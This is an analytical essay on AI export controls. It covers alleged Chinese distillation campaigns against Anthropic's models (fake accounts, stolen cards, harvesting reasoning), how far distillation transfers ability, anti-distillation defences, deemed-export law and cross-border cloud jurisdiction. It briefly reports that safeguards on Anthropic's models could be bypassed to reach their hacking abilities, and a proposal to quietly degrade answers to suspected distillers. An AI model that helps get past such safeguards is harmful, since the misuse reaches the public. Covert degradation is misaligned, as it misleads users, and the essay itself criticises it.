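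The ministry also accused the United States of a double standard. The charge has some merit, since American developers have also trained on other people's work without permission. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries (Fortune, 2026). But such copying does not justify the use of false accounts or stolen payment cards.

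Anthropic's figures are the most detailed available, but Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. The accounts, payments and requests it can see on its own service are good evidence that someone collected the answers. It has less direct evidence of how much those answers improved the finished models. The agencies' advisory supports the allegations, but it may rely partly on records from the companies making them.

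### How much ability distillation can pass on

Published experiments show that distillation can transfer a great deal of mathematical skill. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek reported training smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1. One of these models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1. The same base model solved only 47 per cent when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning without R1's answers.

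A much smaller set of examples can also help. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained another 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions with reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. Its score on the same competition rose from 26.7 to 50 per cent, and to 56.7 per cent when they made it produce longer reasoning. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. The competition has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three percentage points, but the improvement is still large.

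*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), an older study by Arnav Gudibande and colleagues, found much weaker results for general ability. They trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. People rated the models' writing highly, but more careful tests showed little improvement on tasks that the training examples did not cover well.

The most likely explanation is that distillation is good at drawing out and improving abilities the student model already has in part. The student models that succeeded at mathematics started from strong base models and could learn from the teacher's written reasoning. A company without a good base model would still need to train or download one. Anthropic says its own research found "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns collected, but it gives no number.

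These results also qualify Anthropic's argument that chip controls limit distillation. The controls limit the training of a large base model and the collection of answers at very large scale, but they can hardly prevent a training run that uses 16 chips for less than half an hour.

Distillation can also transfer a closed model's abilities to an open-weight model. Anthropic says Zhipu targeted the cyber capabilities of leading American models before releasing GLM 5.3, which Epoch AI later ranked as the best open-weight model at cyber tasks. If training on the American models' answers contributed much to that result, people who never had an account with an American developer can now download some of those capabilities.

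### Defences and penalties

American developers have relied mainly on technical defences. Anthropic looks for coordinated accounts, can require users it suspects to prove their identity, and shows a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, because the summary is less useful for training. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that newer methods have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent.

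That reduction may not be enough to stop a determined company. One per cent of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would be about 1.5 million, nearly twice as many examples as DeepSeek used for its student models. However, the remaining answers may be less useful, and some evidence suggests that the defences have slowed development. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a person familiar with the matter said that Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5 partly because of the defences.

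Strong defences at one company can also send distillers to another. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up on distilling Anthropic's Fable model and switched to an older Claude model and another American developer's leading model because it thought their safeguards were weaker.

Defences against distillation also affect honest customers. According to Zhou, Anthropic reports a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent for its detection system, but that could still mean up to 1,000 mistakes per million legitimate cases. The three agencies suggested that developers quietly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web objected that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it. An open refusal would be much safer for a customer using the model for medical or safety work.

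In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) calls on Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act and on the government to put the companies responsible for distillation campaigns on the Entity List. BIS uses that list to require licences for exports to particular foreign companies. Zhou reports that BIS had not listed any company for distillation by mid-October 2026. But Zhipu and SenseTime were already on the list for other reasons, and that did not stop the campaigns Anthropic alleges. Listing makes it harder for a company to buy American chips and software, but under BIS's letters on cloud services, answering a query is generally not an export.

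### Whether answering a query could need a licence

In June 2026 the Commerce Department briefly took the opposite position and ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos or Fable. It acted after a warning that researchers could bypass safeguards on Anthropic's models and use their hacking abilities. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department later exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos requirement, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

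The department relied on a rule about foreign military intelligence and on its power to place interim controls on emerging technologies. Mayer Brown considers it unprecedented to use these grounds for a worldwide licence requirement covering every foreign person. The order also conflicted with the cloud letters of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which remained on BIS's website. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

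Distillation gives the government its best argument for treating access as a transfer. If enough answers let a competitor reproduce much of a model's ability, supplying them has some of the same effect as supplying the weights. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that BIS does not count merely potential access to technology as a release of it. A user who asks for help with a spreadsheet learns nothing about the weights, and even a distiller receives only answers, from which it must build a different model.

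A narrower theory is that some answers are controlled technology. According to the essay, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that this could apply if an answer contains information necessary to develop a controlled item. The theory fits instructions for making a listed missile part, but it fits distillation poorly as long as the student model is not on the control list, because a set of ordinary coding answers is not necessary for developing any listed product.

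Congress could settle the matter by passing the House version of the Remote Access Security Act, which is broad enough to cover queries. But a licence requirement would directly bind only the provider, and Anthropic already refuses to serve the companies it accuses. Those companies gain access by hiding who they are, so the provider would still have to detect them before refusing them.

The law could help more by setting a minimum standard for all developers, cloud platforms and resellers. If each had to check large customers and investigate signs of coordinated collection, distillers would gain less by moving to the least careful provider. Applying those checks only above a certain volume would spare most users and avoid a repeat of June, when the government's order cut off far more people than it needed to.

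## Foreign nationals and the deemed export rule

Under American law, a company can export technology without sending anything abroad. If a laboratory in San Francisco shows controlled technology to a Chinese engineer on its staff, the law treats this as an export to China, and the laboratory may need a licence. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The rule matters to AI developers because they employ many foreign researchers, who take what they learned with them when they leave.

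### What counts as a release

*Part 734* of BIS's EAR limits deemed exports to technology and source code, so they don't include equipment or object code. A company can therefore let a foreign employee operate a controlled machine or run a compiled program, but it may need a licence to explain how to build either.

A company releases technology when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals the technology, or when the person receives it in speech or writing. A foreign engineer may learn controlled technology by studying a server's circuit diagrams, but not by walking past a rack of servers. Access to properly encrypted files does not count as a release, so a foreign administrator without the decryption key can manage the storage.

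The EAR exclude the results of fundamental research as well as published information. Fundamental research broadly means research that the researchers are free to publish. Universities rely heavily on this exclusion, but it is little help to an AI company that keeps its methods secret.

A release to a foreign national counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer born in China has become a Canadian citizen, the export is therefore to Canada. The rule referred to a person's "home country or countries" (GovInfo, 2014) until BIS rewrote it in 2016. In 2004 the Commerce Department's inspector general wanted to use country of birth instead, but BIS dropped that idea in 2006 after companies and universities objected.

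Permanent residents of the United States and "protected individuals" are exempt, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*. Protected individuals include refugees and people granted asylum. A Chinese citizen with a green card can therefore see anything an American colleague can, but one doing the same job on a temporary visa may need a licence. Employers cannot avoid the rule by hiring only citizens, because immigration law forbids discrimination against protected individuals. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it had turned away refugees and people granted asylum in the mistaken belief that export law required it. The department dropped the case in 2025.

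A similar rule applies abroad. If a British company shows controlled American technology to a Brazilian employee, it makes a deemed reexport to Brazil. BIS waives the licence requirement for many permanent employees if the company is allowed to have the technology. The company may have to check employees from outside a group of close US partners for "substantive contacts" with arms-embargoed countries, such as regular travel or business ties. BIS presumes that employees with such contacts pose a risk. Foreign employers may therefore have to look at a person's connections, while employers in the United States mostly look at citizenship and immigration status.

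### Arms rules and other countries

American arms rules (ITAR) are stricter about nationality, counting every country where the person has ever been a citizen or is now a permanent resident. The Chinese-born Canadian still counts as Chinese under these rules, and the State Department normally refuses arms exports to China.

The arms rules are also stricter about passwords. Under *§ 120.56*, as published by CustomsMobile, a company needs permission to give a foreign person a password or other access information that could open unencrypted technical data. The EAR require permission only if the company knows that an unauthorised release will result.

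Japan's law instead controls the transfer of technology from residents to non-residents. A foreigner normally becomes a resident after six months in the country or on starting a job there, and before 2022 the control generally ended at that point. Since May 2022, guidance from the economy ministry has treated some residents as non-residents if a foreign government or company has strong influence over them. This covers people who still work for a foreign employer, get a large part of their income from a foreign government, or act on its instructions. The guidance applies to Japanese citizens too.

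The European Union has no general deemed export rule. A company in Paris can usually show listed technology to a Chinese employee without a licence, but it needs one if the employee then emails the technology to Beijing. The nearest equivalent is the EU's control on technical assistance, which covers help given to residents of other countries who are temporarily in the EU, but only for weapons and certain military uses. The United Kingdom vets many foreign researchers in sensitive subjects before it grants them a visa. This is simpler for the employer, but the check happens before anyone knows exactly what the researcher will see.

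### Four people in an AI laboratory

Suppose four Chinese citizens work at an American AI company in San Francisco, all on temporary visas.

| Person | Does the company release technology? | Is a licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer who can read the weights | Probably, once she opens the file | Generally not for a general-purpose model |
| Analyst who can run the model but not copy it | Not the weights, though an answer might contain controlled technology | Normally not |
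| Researcher who trains models on a controlled cluster | Not by letting him use the chips | Normally not |
| Designer of the company's own chips | Yes | Depends on the technology |

If model weights are technology, a company releases them to a foreign engineer when she inspects the file. The deemed export rule doesn't cover them if they are object code. Inspection is a slightly artificial test for weights because people learn little from looking at billions of numbers, and the practical danger is that she copies them. Under either classification, the company can normally give her access without a licence now that BIS has rescinded the weights entry.

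The answer would have been only slightly different under the January 2025 rule, had the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforced it. In the rule's preamble, BIS exempted foreign staff of companies headquartered in the United States or the 18 other favoured places. But the regulation itself, in eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, exempted only "permanent regular employees", meaning people employed for at least a year, or long-term contractors who work full-time and only for the company, under its direction and with a confidentiality agreement.

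The Chinese engineer would therefore have needed no licence if she had a permanent job. A Chinese student on a three-month internship would have needed one to see the same file, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would probably have refused it. An Iranian engineer with a permanent job might also have needed a licence, because the exemption applied only to the regional-stability control, and BIS also controlled the weights on anti-terrorism grounds for Iran, Syria and North Korea.

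These exemptions left a large gap. An American developer could have shown the weights to hundreds of Chinese employees without asking BIS for permission, even though BIS would normally have refused to let an Indian company hold the same weights.

The analyst who runs the model only uses a machine, because the weights stay on the company's servers. The Commerce Department's short-lived order of June 2026 on Anthropic's models did not distinguish between using a model and receiving its weights.

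The researcher can train a model on thousands of the cluster's chips, even though the company could not ship those chips to Beijing without a licence, because the deemed export rule does not cover hardware. The headquarters tests in the chip rules apply to companies, regardless of their employees' citizenship. The same reasoning applies to the four Chinese engineers who rented servers in Malaysia, since using a chip is not a deemed reexport either.

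Training staff to use the cluster could still involve a release. *Deemed Export*, guidance from SLAC, a national laboratory in California, lists hands-on training that involves "use" technology for controlled equipment as an example. But BIS normally requires "use" technology to cover all six activities from operation to refurbishing, and showing a researcher how to submit a training job covers far less.

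**The chip designer** is the clearest case of a release among the four, because design files and conversations with colleagues convey knowledge of how to make a controlled product. Yet the eCFR shows that, as of June 2026, the special licence requirements for advanced AI chips did not apply to deemed exports. The designer could therefore work in San Francisco on drawings that the company could not email to him in Shanghai without a licence.

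Other controls may still apply to the designer. The eCFR lists a separate control on technology for gate-all-around transistors, which control current from every side and are used in the newest chips. A company could generally share this technology with a French employee without a licence, but not with a newly hired Chinese employee. Staff from China and certain other countries who already had their jobs on 6 September 2024 come under a general licence. The US list also controls technology for designing some fast processor cores on national-security grounds, so the designer's employer would have to classify each part of his work.

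### The prosecution of J. Reece Roth

The best-known criminal case about sharing technology with foreign students involved arms export rules. J. Reece Roth was an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee and an expert on plasma, an electrically charged gas. In the mid-2000s he worked on an Air Force project run by a local company, Atmospheric Glow Technologies. The project aimed to steer small military drones with plasma devices on the wings, which would change the airflow without moving flaps.

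Two graduate students joined the work, Xin Dai from China and Truman Bonds from the United States. Bonds was supposed to handle the controlled data at the company while Dai did other work at the university. In practice the team shared reports and results, so the two students' work did not stay separate. Roth later wanted an Iranian student, Sirous Nourgostar, to replace Dai.

In 2006, shortly before Roth left on a lecture tour of China, the university's export control officer warned him that the project was subject to export rules. Roth took project documents with him, some on paper and some electronic. While there, he had a paper containing project data sent to him through a Chinese colleague's email account. The charges therefore covered ordinary exports to China as well as the students' access in Tennessee.

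In September 2008 a jury convicted Roth of conspiracy, wire fraud and fifteen counts of exporting defence articles and services without a licence. The company pleaded guilty, as did Daniel Sherman, a physicist there and a former student of Roth's. In July 2009 a judge sentenced Roth to four years in prison.

Roth argued on appeal that the data did not count as defence articles, and that prosecutors should have had to prove he knew they were on the Munitions List. The appeals court rejected both arguments in January 2011. It held that prosecutors had to show only that he knew his conduct was unlawful, and the warnings he had received made this much easier to prove. Prosecutors did not have to prove that China or Iran had gained anything, and they charged neither student.

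The arms rules applied because the Air Force wanted the results for military drones. A professor who showed a foreign student the weights of a commercial chatbot would be in a very different position. But the failed separation between Dai and Bonds is still a warning to AI companies. Researchers on one project constantly exchange code, results and advice, so it is hard to restrict certain files to only some of them.

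### Security and the cost to employers

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the security case at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, saying that some of the industry's secrets were worth $100 million and amounted to a few lines of code. An employee could memorize those lines and take them past any physical check at the door. The deemed export rule was designed for this kind of knowledge.

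The January 2025 control covered only model weights, not unpublished training methods. A foreign employee could carry the methods home far more easily, because nobody can memorise weights. To use the deemed export rule against the loss Amodei described, a government would have to add these methods to its control list. That would be difficult because developers change them constantly and outside researchers often rediscover them.

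Security measures such as limits on copying protect model weights better than a nationality rule does. They also restrict American citizens, whom the deemed export rule doesn't cover. An employee's nationality may still indicate some risk, since the Chinese government can pressure Chinese citizens whose families live in China. But the rule exempts green-card holders, even though the government can pressure those with relatives in China in the same way.

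A broad control would be a heavy burden because many researchers would need licences. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top fifth of those working at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. Many of those who studied in China will since have become permanent residents or citizens, so fewer would need licences than these figures suggest. The number would still be large, as Chinese applicants often wait years for a green card because of per-country limits.

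Most of these researchers also seem to stay. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still there in 2025. That weakens the argument that the United States is mainly training its competitors' staff. A licence requirement could lead more of them to leave, since researchers who cannot join the main project have a good reason to work elsewhere.

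BIS returns any licence application that names several foreign persons, so a laboratory with 200 affected employees would have to file 200 applications, each with a copy of the person's passport, visa and work authorisation. Employers may face the question before they hire someone, because they must certify on one common visa form whether the job will require an export licence, as New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* explains. Large companies have lawyers to handle this, but a start-up may choose another candidate instead, which could be unlawful if the person it rejects is a refugee.

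In 2007 a government advisory committee chaired by Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, recommended replacing the rule with a simpler one that would cover a much shorter list of technology and consider a person's ties more broadly, not just their latest citizenship. Japan's guidance now takes a similar approach to personal ties. Its test is better aimed at the risk because it covers a Japanese citizen who is secretly on a Beijing company's payroll, but not a Chinese engineer with no such connection. However, employers in Japan have to rely largely on what people declare about their income and other jobs, so a determined spy could lie.

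## Which state's law applies to a cloud service that crosses borders

Several governments may have some right to regulate a cloud service, because the chip, the provider, the customer and the finished model can be in four different countries. A deemed export usually involves one employer and one employee in the same country, so it is clear which government's rules apply.

Suppose a Singaporean company runs a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, with 1,000 GB300 chips. Nvidia designed the chips in California, but TSMC made them in Taiwan and they have never been in the United States. The company bought them in 2025 to serve local businesses. In December 2026 it rents all of them to the Indonesian subsidiary of a Chinese firm. The subsidiary trains a general-purpose chatbot and downloads its weights to the group's office in Frankfurt.

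### What each state requires

Under customary international law, a state may regulate people or conduct abroad only if it has a genuine connection with them. *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law* (Voetelink, 2023) describes the connections that states generally accept. A state may regulate what happens on its territory and what its nationals do anywhere. It may also regulate foreigners abroad whose conduct threatens its security or other vital interests (the protective principle). A more disputed doctrine lets a state regulate conduct abroad that has direct, substantial and foreseeable effects inside the state.

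More than one state can have such a connection to the same deal. Leaving aside weapons programmes and military users, the position in Johor is roughly this:

| State | Connection | Licence for the rental? | Licence to download the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | The chips are there | No | No |
| Taiwan | TSMC made the chips there | No | No |
| United States | The chips' design, and the tools used to make them | Yes | No |
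| Singapore | The provider is Singaporean | No | No |
| Indonesia | The customer is an Indonesian company | No | No |
| China | The customer's parent is Chinese | No | Possibly, if restricted Chinese technology goes with them |
| Germany | The weights arrive there | No | No |

Malaysia could regulate the data centre more easily than any other state, because the building is on its territory. Since July 2025 it has required a permit for the export, transhipment or transit of high-performance AI chips of American origin. The Singaporean company would need a permit to move its servers to another country, but not to let a foreign customer log in.

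Taiwan controls the export of the chips if they are on its list of strategic goods. Its Foreign Trade Act requires exporters of such goods to declare the end use and end user truthfully, and forbids them to change either without permission. These rules could matter if the seller knew of the Chinese customer from the start, but they are a poor basis for pursuing an operator in Malaysia that finds a new customer a year later.

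Singapore may regulate its own companies abroad, but its Strategic Goods (Control) Act deals mainly with goods and technology leaving or passing through Singapore, and with the brokering of certain sensitive items. Neither the chips nor the weights enter Singapore. The Act would be relevant if engineers in Singapore ran the cluster and emailed listed technology to the customer.

Indonesia has long had no general law on dual-use exports, so it has little law to apply to the subsidiary. Germany's controls, which come mostly from EU law, apply when something leaves the EU, not when it arrives. The Frankfurt office would not normally need a licence even if it later sent the weights to Beijing, because the EU's control list does not name the weights of general-purpose models.

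China is connected through the parent company and whatever the parent sent abroad. If engineers in Beijing supplied restricted technology or sensitive data for the training, China may regulate that transfer, wherever the chips are.

Only the United States requires a licence for the rental, even though it has no territorial connection to it and neither the provider nor the customer is American. The licence is required because the chips have a combined TPP of 60 million, five times the threshold in § 744.24, and the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

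The headquarters test only determines which customers need a licence, and does not give the United States jurisdiction. The International Court of Justice held in the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970 that a company normally has the nationality of the state where it is incorporated, so the subsidiary is Indonesian. If a court looked through to the parent, it would find a Chinese company, which would support a claim by China. US authority over the deal therefore has to come from the chips.

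### How US jurisdiction follows the chip

The foreign direct product rule, which dates from 1959, can apply to foreign goods made with American technology even if they contain no American parts. In *Out of Control*, Teter (2026) divides the rule into three tests, which cover the product itself, what went into making it, and where or to whom it is going.

The GB300 meets the product test because it is on the US list of advanced chips. It meets the test on inputs if the chip itself, the factory that made it, or a major piece of equipment in that factory is the direct product of listed American technology or software. The test on inputs covers practically every advanced chip. Designers rely on American software, and even ASML's Dutch-built machines contain many American components, as the international law site Völkerrechtsblog explains.

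When BIS introduced the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips in October 2022, the destination test limited it to items going to China or into products bound for China, with a further provision for technology from Chinese companies. The Diffusion Rule extended the destination test worldwide, and Morrison Foerster noted that this change survived the Diffusion Rule's rescission.

The chips in Johor were therefore subject to the EAR from the day they left the factory in Taiwan, but in 2025 a Singaporean company with no Chinese parent could generally buy them for Malaysia without a licence. The licence requirement arose in December 2026, when the company changed the chips' use by renting them to the Chinese firm's subsidiary.

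The test on inputs can bring a foreign product under American export controls because of the machines used to make its parts. Teter describes how Seagate, an Irish company that makes disk drives, used machines in Singapore to coat parts of the drives. The machines were products of listed American technology. The drives were ordinary goods that needed no licence for most buyers, but Seagate sold them to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and the version of the rule that applies to Huawei has no product test. BIS imposed a $300 million penalty on Seagate in 2023.

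The United States can apply its export controls to the chip in Johor, but it has much more difficulty applying them to the weights once they are in Frankfurt. A lawyer could argue that the weights are a direct product of American software, since the EAR define a direct product as the "immediate product" of technology or software, including processes and services. The weights would still fail the product test, because no entry on the US control list now covers them. BIS seems to have doubted whether the ordinary rule reached weights, since it wrote a special provision for them in the Diffusion Rule, now rescinded. The answer might differ if the customer had started from an American company's closed model, since the finished weights could then contain American technology.

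The claim also depends on the chips being designed or made with American tools. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break US rules, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology. If Chinese companies come to design and make such chips entirely with their own software and machines, the Singaporean company could use them without falling under the foreign direct product rule.

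There is also a domestic objection. ECRA gives the President power over items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". Teter argues that this wording did not change the limits of that jurisdiction, and that American courts should read an ambiguous statute consistently with international law. This argument is more persuasive against the version of the rule used for Huawei than against the one for advanced chips. When Congress passed ECRA in 2018, a rule covering listed products made abroad with American technology was almost sixty years old, and Congress gave no sign of wanting to abolish it.

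### Who exports data that sits in a cloud

A state that controls technology also has to decide who exported a file and where it went. Cloud providers often keep copies in several countries, and the customer may not know which ones. These questions matter more for files such as the designs of an advanced chip than for the weights in Frankfurt, which no control list covers.

Under the EU's dual-use regulation, the exporter of electronic data is whoever "decides to transmit" it or to make it available to someone outside the EU. If the Frankfurt office let a colleague in Beijing download listed chip designs, the exporter would be the office, not the German company that hosted the files, as long as that company only stored them. Since somebody nearly always makes the decision, this rule avoids the odd result of BIS's 2009 letter, in which controlled data could leave the country without anyone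 being the exporter.

But the person who decides may be outside Europe. If a manager in Jakarta controls the Frankfurt account, the manager's company is still the exporter under the regulation, and the company must apply for a licence in the member state where the items are located. If a file has copies in Germany, Ireland and Finland, that could be any of the three. Under a strict reading of the regulation, putting listed technology on a server in Singapore is also an export, even if only staff in Frankfurt can open it.

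The United Kingdom is less strict about where servers are. Under its guidance, the need for a licence depends mainly on where the sender and the intended recipient are. A company in London can normally store controlled designs on a foreign server for its UK staff without a licence, provided it secures them against everyone else. It needs a licence if a colleague abroad opens them, even if the server is in London.

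Japan reaches a similar result by looking at the purpose of the contract. Its economy ministry has said a company that rents foreign storage only for its own use is generally not supplying technology to a foreigner, so it needs no licence. This does not hold if the company knows the storage provider will read or use the files, or if it is actually using the storage to pass them to someone else.

The American exclusion for end-to-end encrypted data, in § 734.18 of the EAR, is more precise than any of these. It requires that nobody between the sender's systems and the recipient's, including the cloud provider, have the means to decrypt the data. The data also must not be stored in Russia or a Country Group D:5 state, but this condition does not cover data that only passes through China on the internet.

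A Californian chip designer can keep an encrypted backup of its drawings in Johor without this counting as an export. If it gives an engineer in Malaysia the key, the engineer's access is a release of technology and may need a licence. The exclusion for encrypted data also doesn't apply if the cloud provider has to decrypt the files to process them, as many ordinary computing services do.

The exclusion applies only to software and technology, so the Singaporean company would still need a licence for its chips even if it encrypted every file its customer uploaded.

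### Chinese law on the other side of the deal

If the Singaporean company obeys the US government and closes the account, it may face legal trouble in China. In January 2021, China's Commerce Ministry issued rules against foreign laws that unjustifiably restrict Chinese companies' business with third countries. The ministry can order people in China not to comply with such a law. A Chinese company that loses money because someone complied anyway can sue for compensation in a Chinese court.

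The rental fits these rules fairly well, because an American law keeps a Chinese group from dealing with a Singaporean provider. But the rules protect Chinese citizens and organisations, and the customer is an Indonesian company, so its Chinese parent would probably have to show that the loss was its own. The ministry would also need to have issued an order against the American rule.

The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which China passed in June 2021, is broader. It forbids any organisation or individual to carry out or help carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and organisations. The Commerce Ministry invoked it in May 2025, warning that anyone who helped enforce the American guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips might be breaking Chinese law.

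These laws are a serious problem for a company with factories or customers in China, but a much smaller one for a provider whose whole business is in Johor. Most such providers would obey the United States, because a Chinese judgment is hard to collect from a company with no assets in China, while BIS can cut that company off from the chips it needs to stay in business.

China has also begun to control its goods after they leave the country, much as the United States does. In October 2025 it announced licence requirements for some foreign products in which Chinese rare earths make up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value, and for some made with Chinese rare-earth technology. In November it suspended these requirements for a year as part of a trade truce. In January 2026 the Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) tightened controls on dual-use exports to Japan after remarks by Japan's leader about Taiwan.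 It also warned that people in other countries could be held liable if they passed such Chinese goods on to Japan.

China could use the same power against states that help enforce American chip controls. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, says China has so far rarely imposed overt export controls on Southeast Asian countries, and attributes this restraint to its economic interests in the region.

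### The Manus review

In 2026 China made its boldest claim over a company that had moved abroad when it forced Meta to give up Manus. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks by itself. According to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, engineers at a company in Beijing built the early version. The founders set up a Singaporean company around 2023 and moved the headquarters and core team to Singapore in mid-2025. On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta, in a deal the press valued at $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

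At first, China seemed likely to use export controls against the Meta-Manus deal. On 8 January the Commerce Ministry said it would assess whether the deal complied with the rules on export control, technology exports and outbound investment. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal* cites a Financial Times report that the ministry had begun to examine whether moving Manus's staff and technology to Singapore had required an export licence.

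But when China acted on 27 April, it used a different law. OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reported that the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited the purchase in a single sentence that did not name Meta. The office that reviews foreign investment for threats to national security issued the order. No Chinese authority has publicly found that Manus broke the export rules.

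That may be because it was doubtful that the export rules applied. TechNode's *China bars foreign investment in Manus AI project* (2026) describes core AI algorithms in general as restricted exports. Chambers' account is more convincing because it examines the wording of China's technology export catalogue. The relevant entry covers technologies such as speech recognition and AI interaction interfaces only if they are specially designed for Chinese or China's minority languages. An agent built mainly for customers abroad might not be covered.

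The investment law gave China more room to intervene. It covers foreign investment in China made "directly or indirectly", and the order referred to the Manus "project" instead of any particular company. The order gave no explanation and Chinese law allows no appeal against it, so Chambers had to infer the reasoning. The research began in China, the same product and team continued in Singapore, and Meta's purchase would have put the whole project under American control. On that view, Meta was investing indirectly in a Chinese business by buying a Singaporean company.

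The legal argument omits the practical power China also had over people and companies. According to TechNode, two affiliated companies in Beijing remained active after the move.

The parties complied, though the deal had already closed. By June, Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus (Lee, 2026, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*). In August, Manus told its users that it was an independent company again and would delete some of their data on the 24th (Stanciuc, 2026, *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block*). The shares could go back to their former owners, but Meta's engineers may still know what they learned before the separation.

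In *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026), the Beijing lawyer Kenneth Zhou concludes that moving a company's headquarters abroad will not protect it if its technology, staff or data remain closely tied to China. China has since written this approach into its outbound-investment rules. According to The Next Web's *China formalises tougher outbound-investment rules after the Meta-Manus blockade*, technology, intellectual property and key staff can now trigger a review even if the company for sale is formally foreign.

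China could treat the chatbot trained in Johor the same way if the Chinese group tried to sell the Indonesian subsidiary and its model to an American buyer. It could call the model a Chinese project, whatever chips it was trained on. The United States would then have had a say in the training and China in the sale, but Malaysia and Indonesia might have had no say in either.

### Objections in international law

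The most successful challenge to American export jurisdiction came from Europe. In 1982 the United States tried to obstruct a gas pipeline from Siberia. It restricted sales to the Soviet Union by American-owned companies abroad and by foreign companies using American technical data. The European Community replied that goods and technology have no nationality, so a French compressor did not become American because its design was. It also argued that no accepted rule let a state control people abroad because of the technology they used. President Reagan lifted the restrictions that November, after negotiations with his allies.

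The same objection applies in Johor. The chips' American design does not give them American nationality. The effects doctrine is not a much better basis for US jurisdiction. Teter considers the chain from a foreign sale to harm in the United States too indirect and speculative. The protective principle is the best remaining justification.

Voetelink thinks national security is, in principle, a sufficient basis for applying the recent US rules to foreigners abroad. The United States justified the pipeline controls on foreign policy grounds, which are not an accepted basis for such regulation, but it has consistently cited national security for the recent rules. Voetelink admits that developing AI is far from the traditional examples of threats to security, such as espionage and counterfeiting currency. He accepts the American concern partly because China has a policy of using civilian technology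 for its armed forces. But he also warns that a state can abuse this basis for jurisdiction by defining its security too broadly, and he wants the United States to explain better why each rule is necessary.

Conflict of Laws' *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction (Part II)* takes the opposite view and lists the foreign direct product rules among the American measures that appear to break customary international law. Teter considers a rule defensible if it covers specific dangerous products, but not if it forbids sales of almost anything with a chip in it to hundreds of companies. By that test, the American claim in Johor is relatively strong, because it concerns a short list of powerful chips and exempts small rentals and recommender systems.

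The weak point in the US position is its treatment of American companies. Since § 744.24 probably does not cover rentals in Oregon, Malaysia could reasonably ask why the same rental in Johor threatens American security. The exemption that lets American companies bring new chips into Malaysia without a licence also appears to give them a commercial advantage over the Singaporean provider.

The main world trade agreement, the GATT, bans most export restrictions but lets states protect their "essential security interests". In 2019, a World Trade Organization panel ruled on this exception in a dispute over Russian restrictions on Ukrainian transit traffic. It held that states mostly decide for themselves what those interests are, but must do so in good faith and may not relabel a commercial interest as a security one.

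Teter sees evidence of bad faith in the trade truce of 2025, in which the United States suspended a rule extending its blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones, and China suspended its rare-earth controls. This evidence is weaker than Teter suggests, because governments also bargain over missiles, which clearly bear on security. China's controls threatened supplies that American arms makers need, so the United States may have traded one security interest for another.

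Two states' laws can lawfully overlap. *The New Global Corporate Regulatory Power* replies to critics that a state needs only a genuine connection to what it regulates, even if the same company then faces conflicting duties from two states. *Extraterritoriality's Empire* (2024) acknowledges that few international lawyers dispute states' broad power to legislate abroad, but argues that peoples' right to self-determination should limit it. Malaysia has chosen to control shipments of AI chips but not their use by remote customers. The American rule, in which Malaysian voters had no say, overrides that choice for a data center in Johor.

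A government would struggle to find a court in which to test these arguments. Teter sees no international tribunal with both the jurisdiction to rule against the United States and the power to enforce its judgment. The Europeans won in 1982 by negotiating, because Washington needed their cooperation as allies against the Soviet Union. Malaysia has less to bargain with, because its data centres depend on chips that the United States can stop supplying.

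## Detecting and punishing violations

American law may cover a rental of computing power in Johor, but BIS can act on a violation only if it learns of one. Its chances of learning depend on what records the deal leaves and whether the people who hold those records must show them to an American official.

### What each route leaves behind

| Route | Record | Who holds it | Can BIS obtain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
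| Chip shipment | Customs declarations | Customs agencies and carriers | Yes for exports from the United States, otherwise only with a foreign agency's help |
| | Serial numbers | Chip maker, server maker and owner | Yes from American sellers, with more difficulty from later owners |
| | Site visits | The visiting officer | Only if the operator and the host government let the officer in |
| Rented computing power | Contracts and bills | Provider | By subpoena from an American provider, from a foreign one mainly as a licence condition |
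| | Ownership records | Company registries and the customer | Depends on the country |
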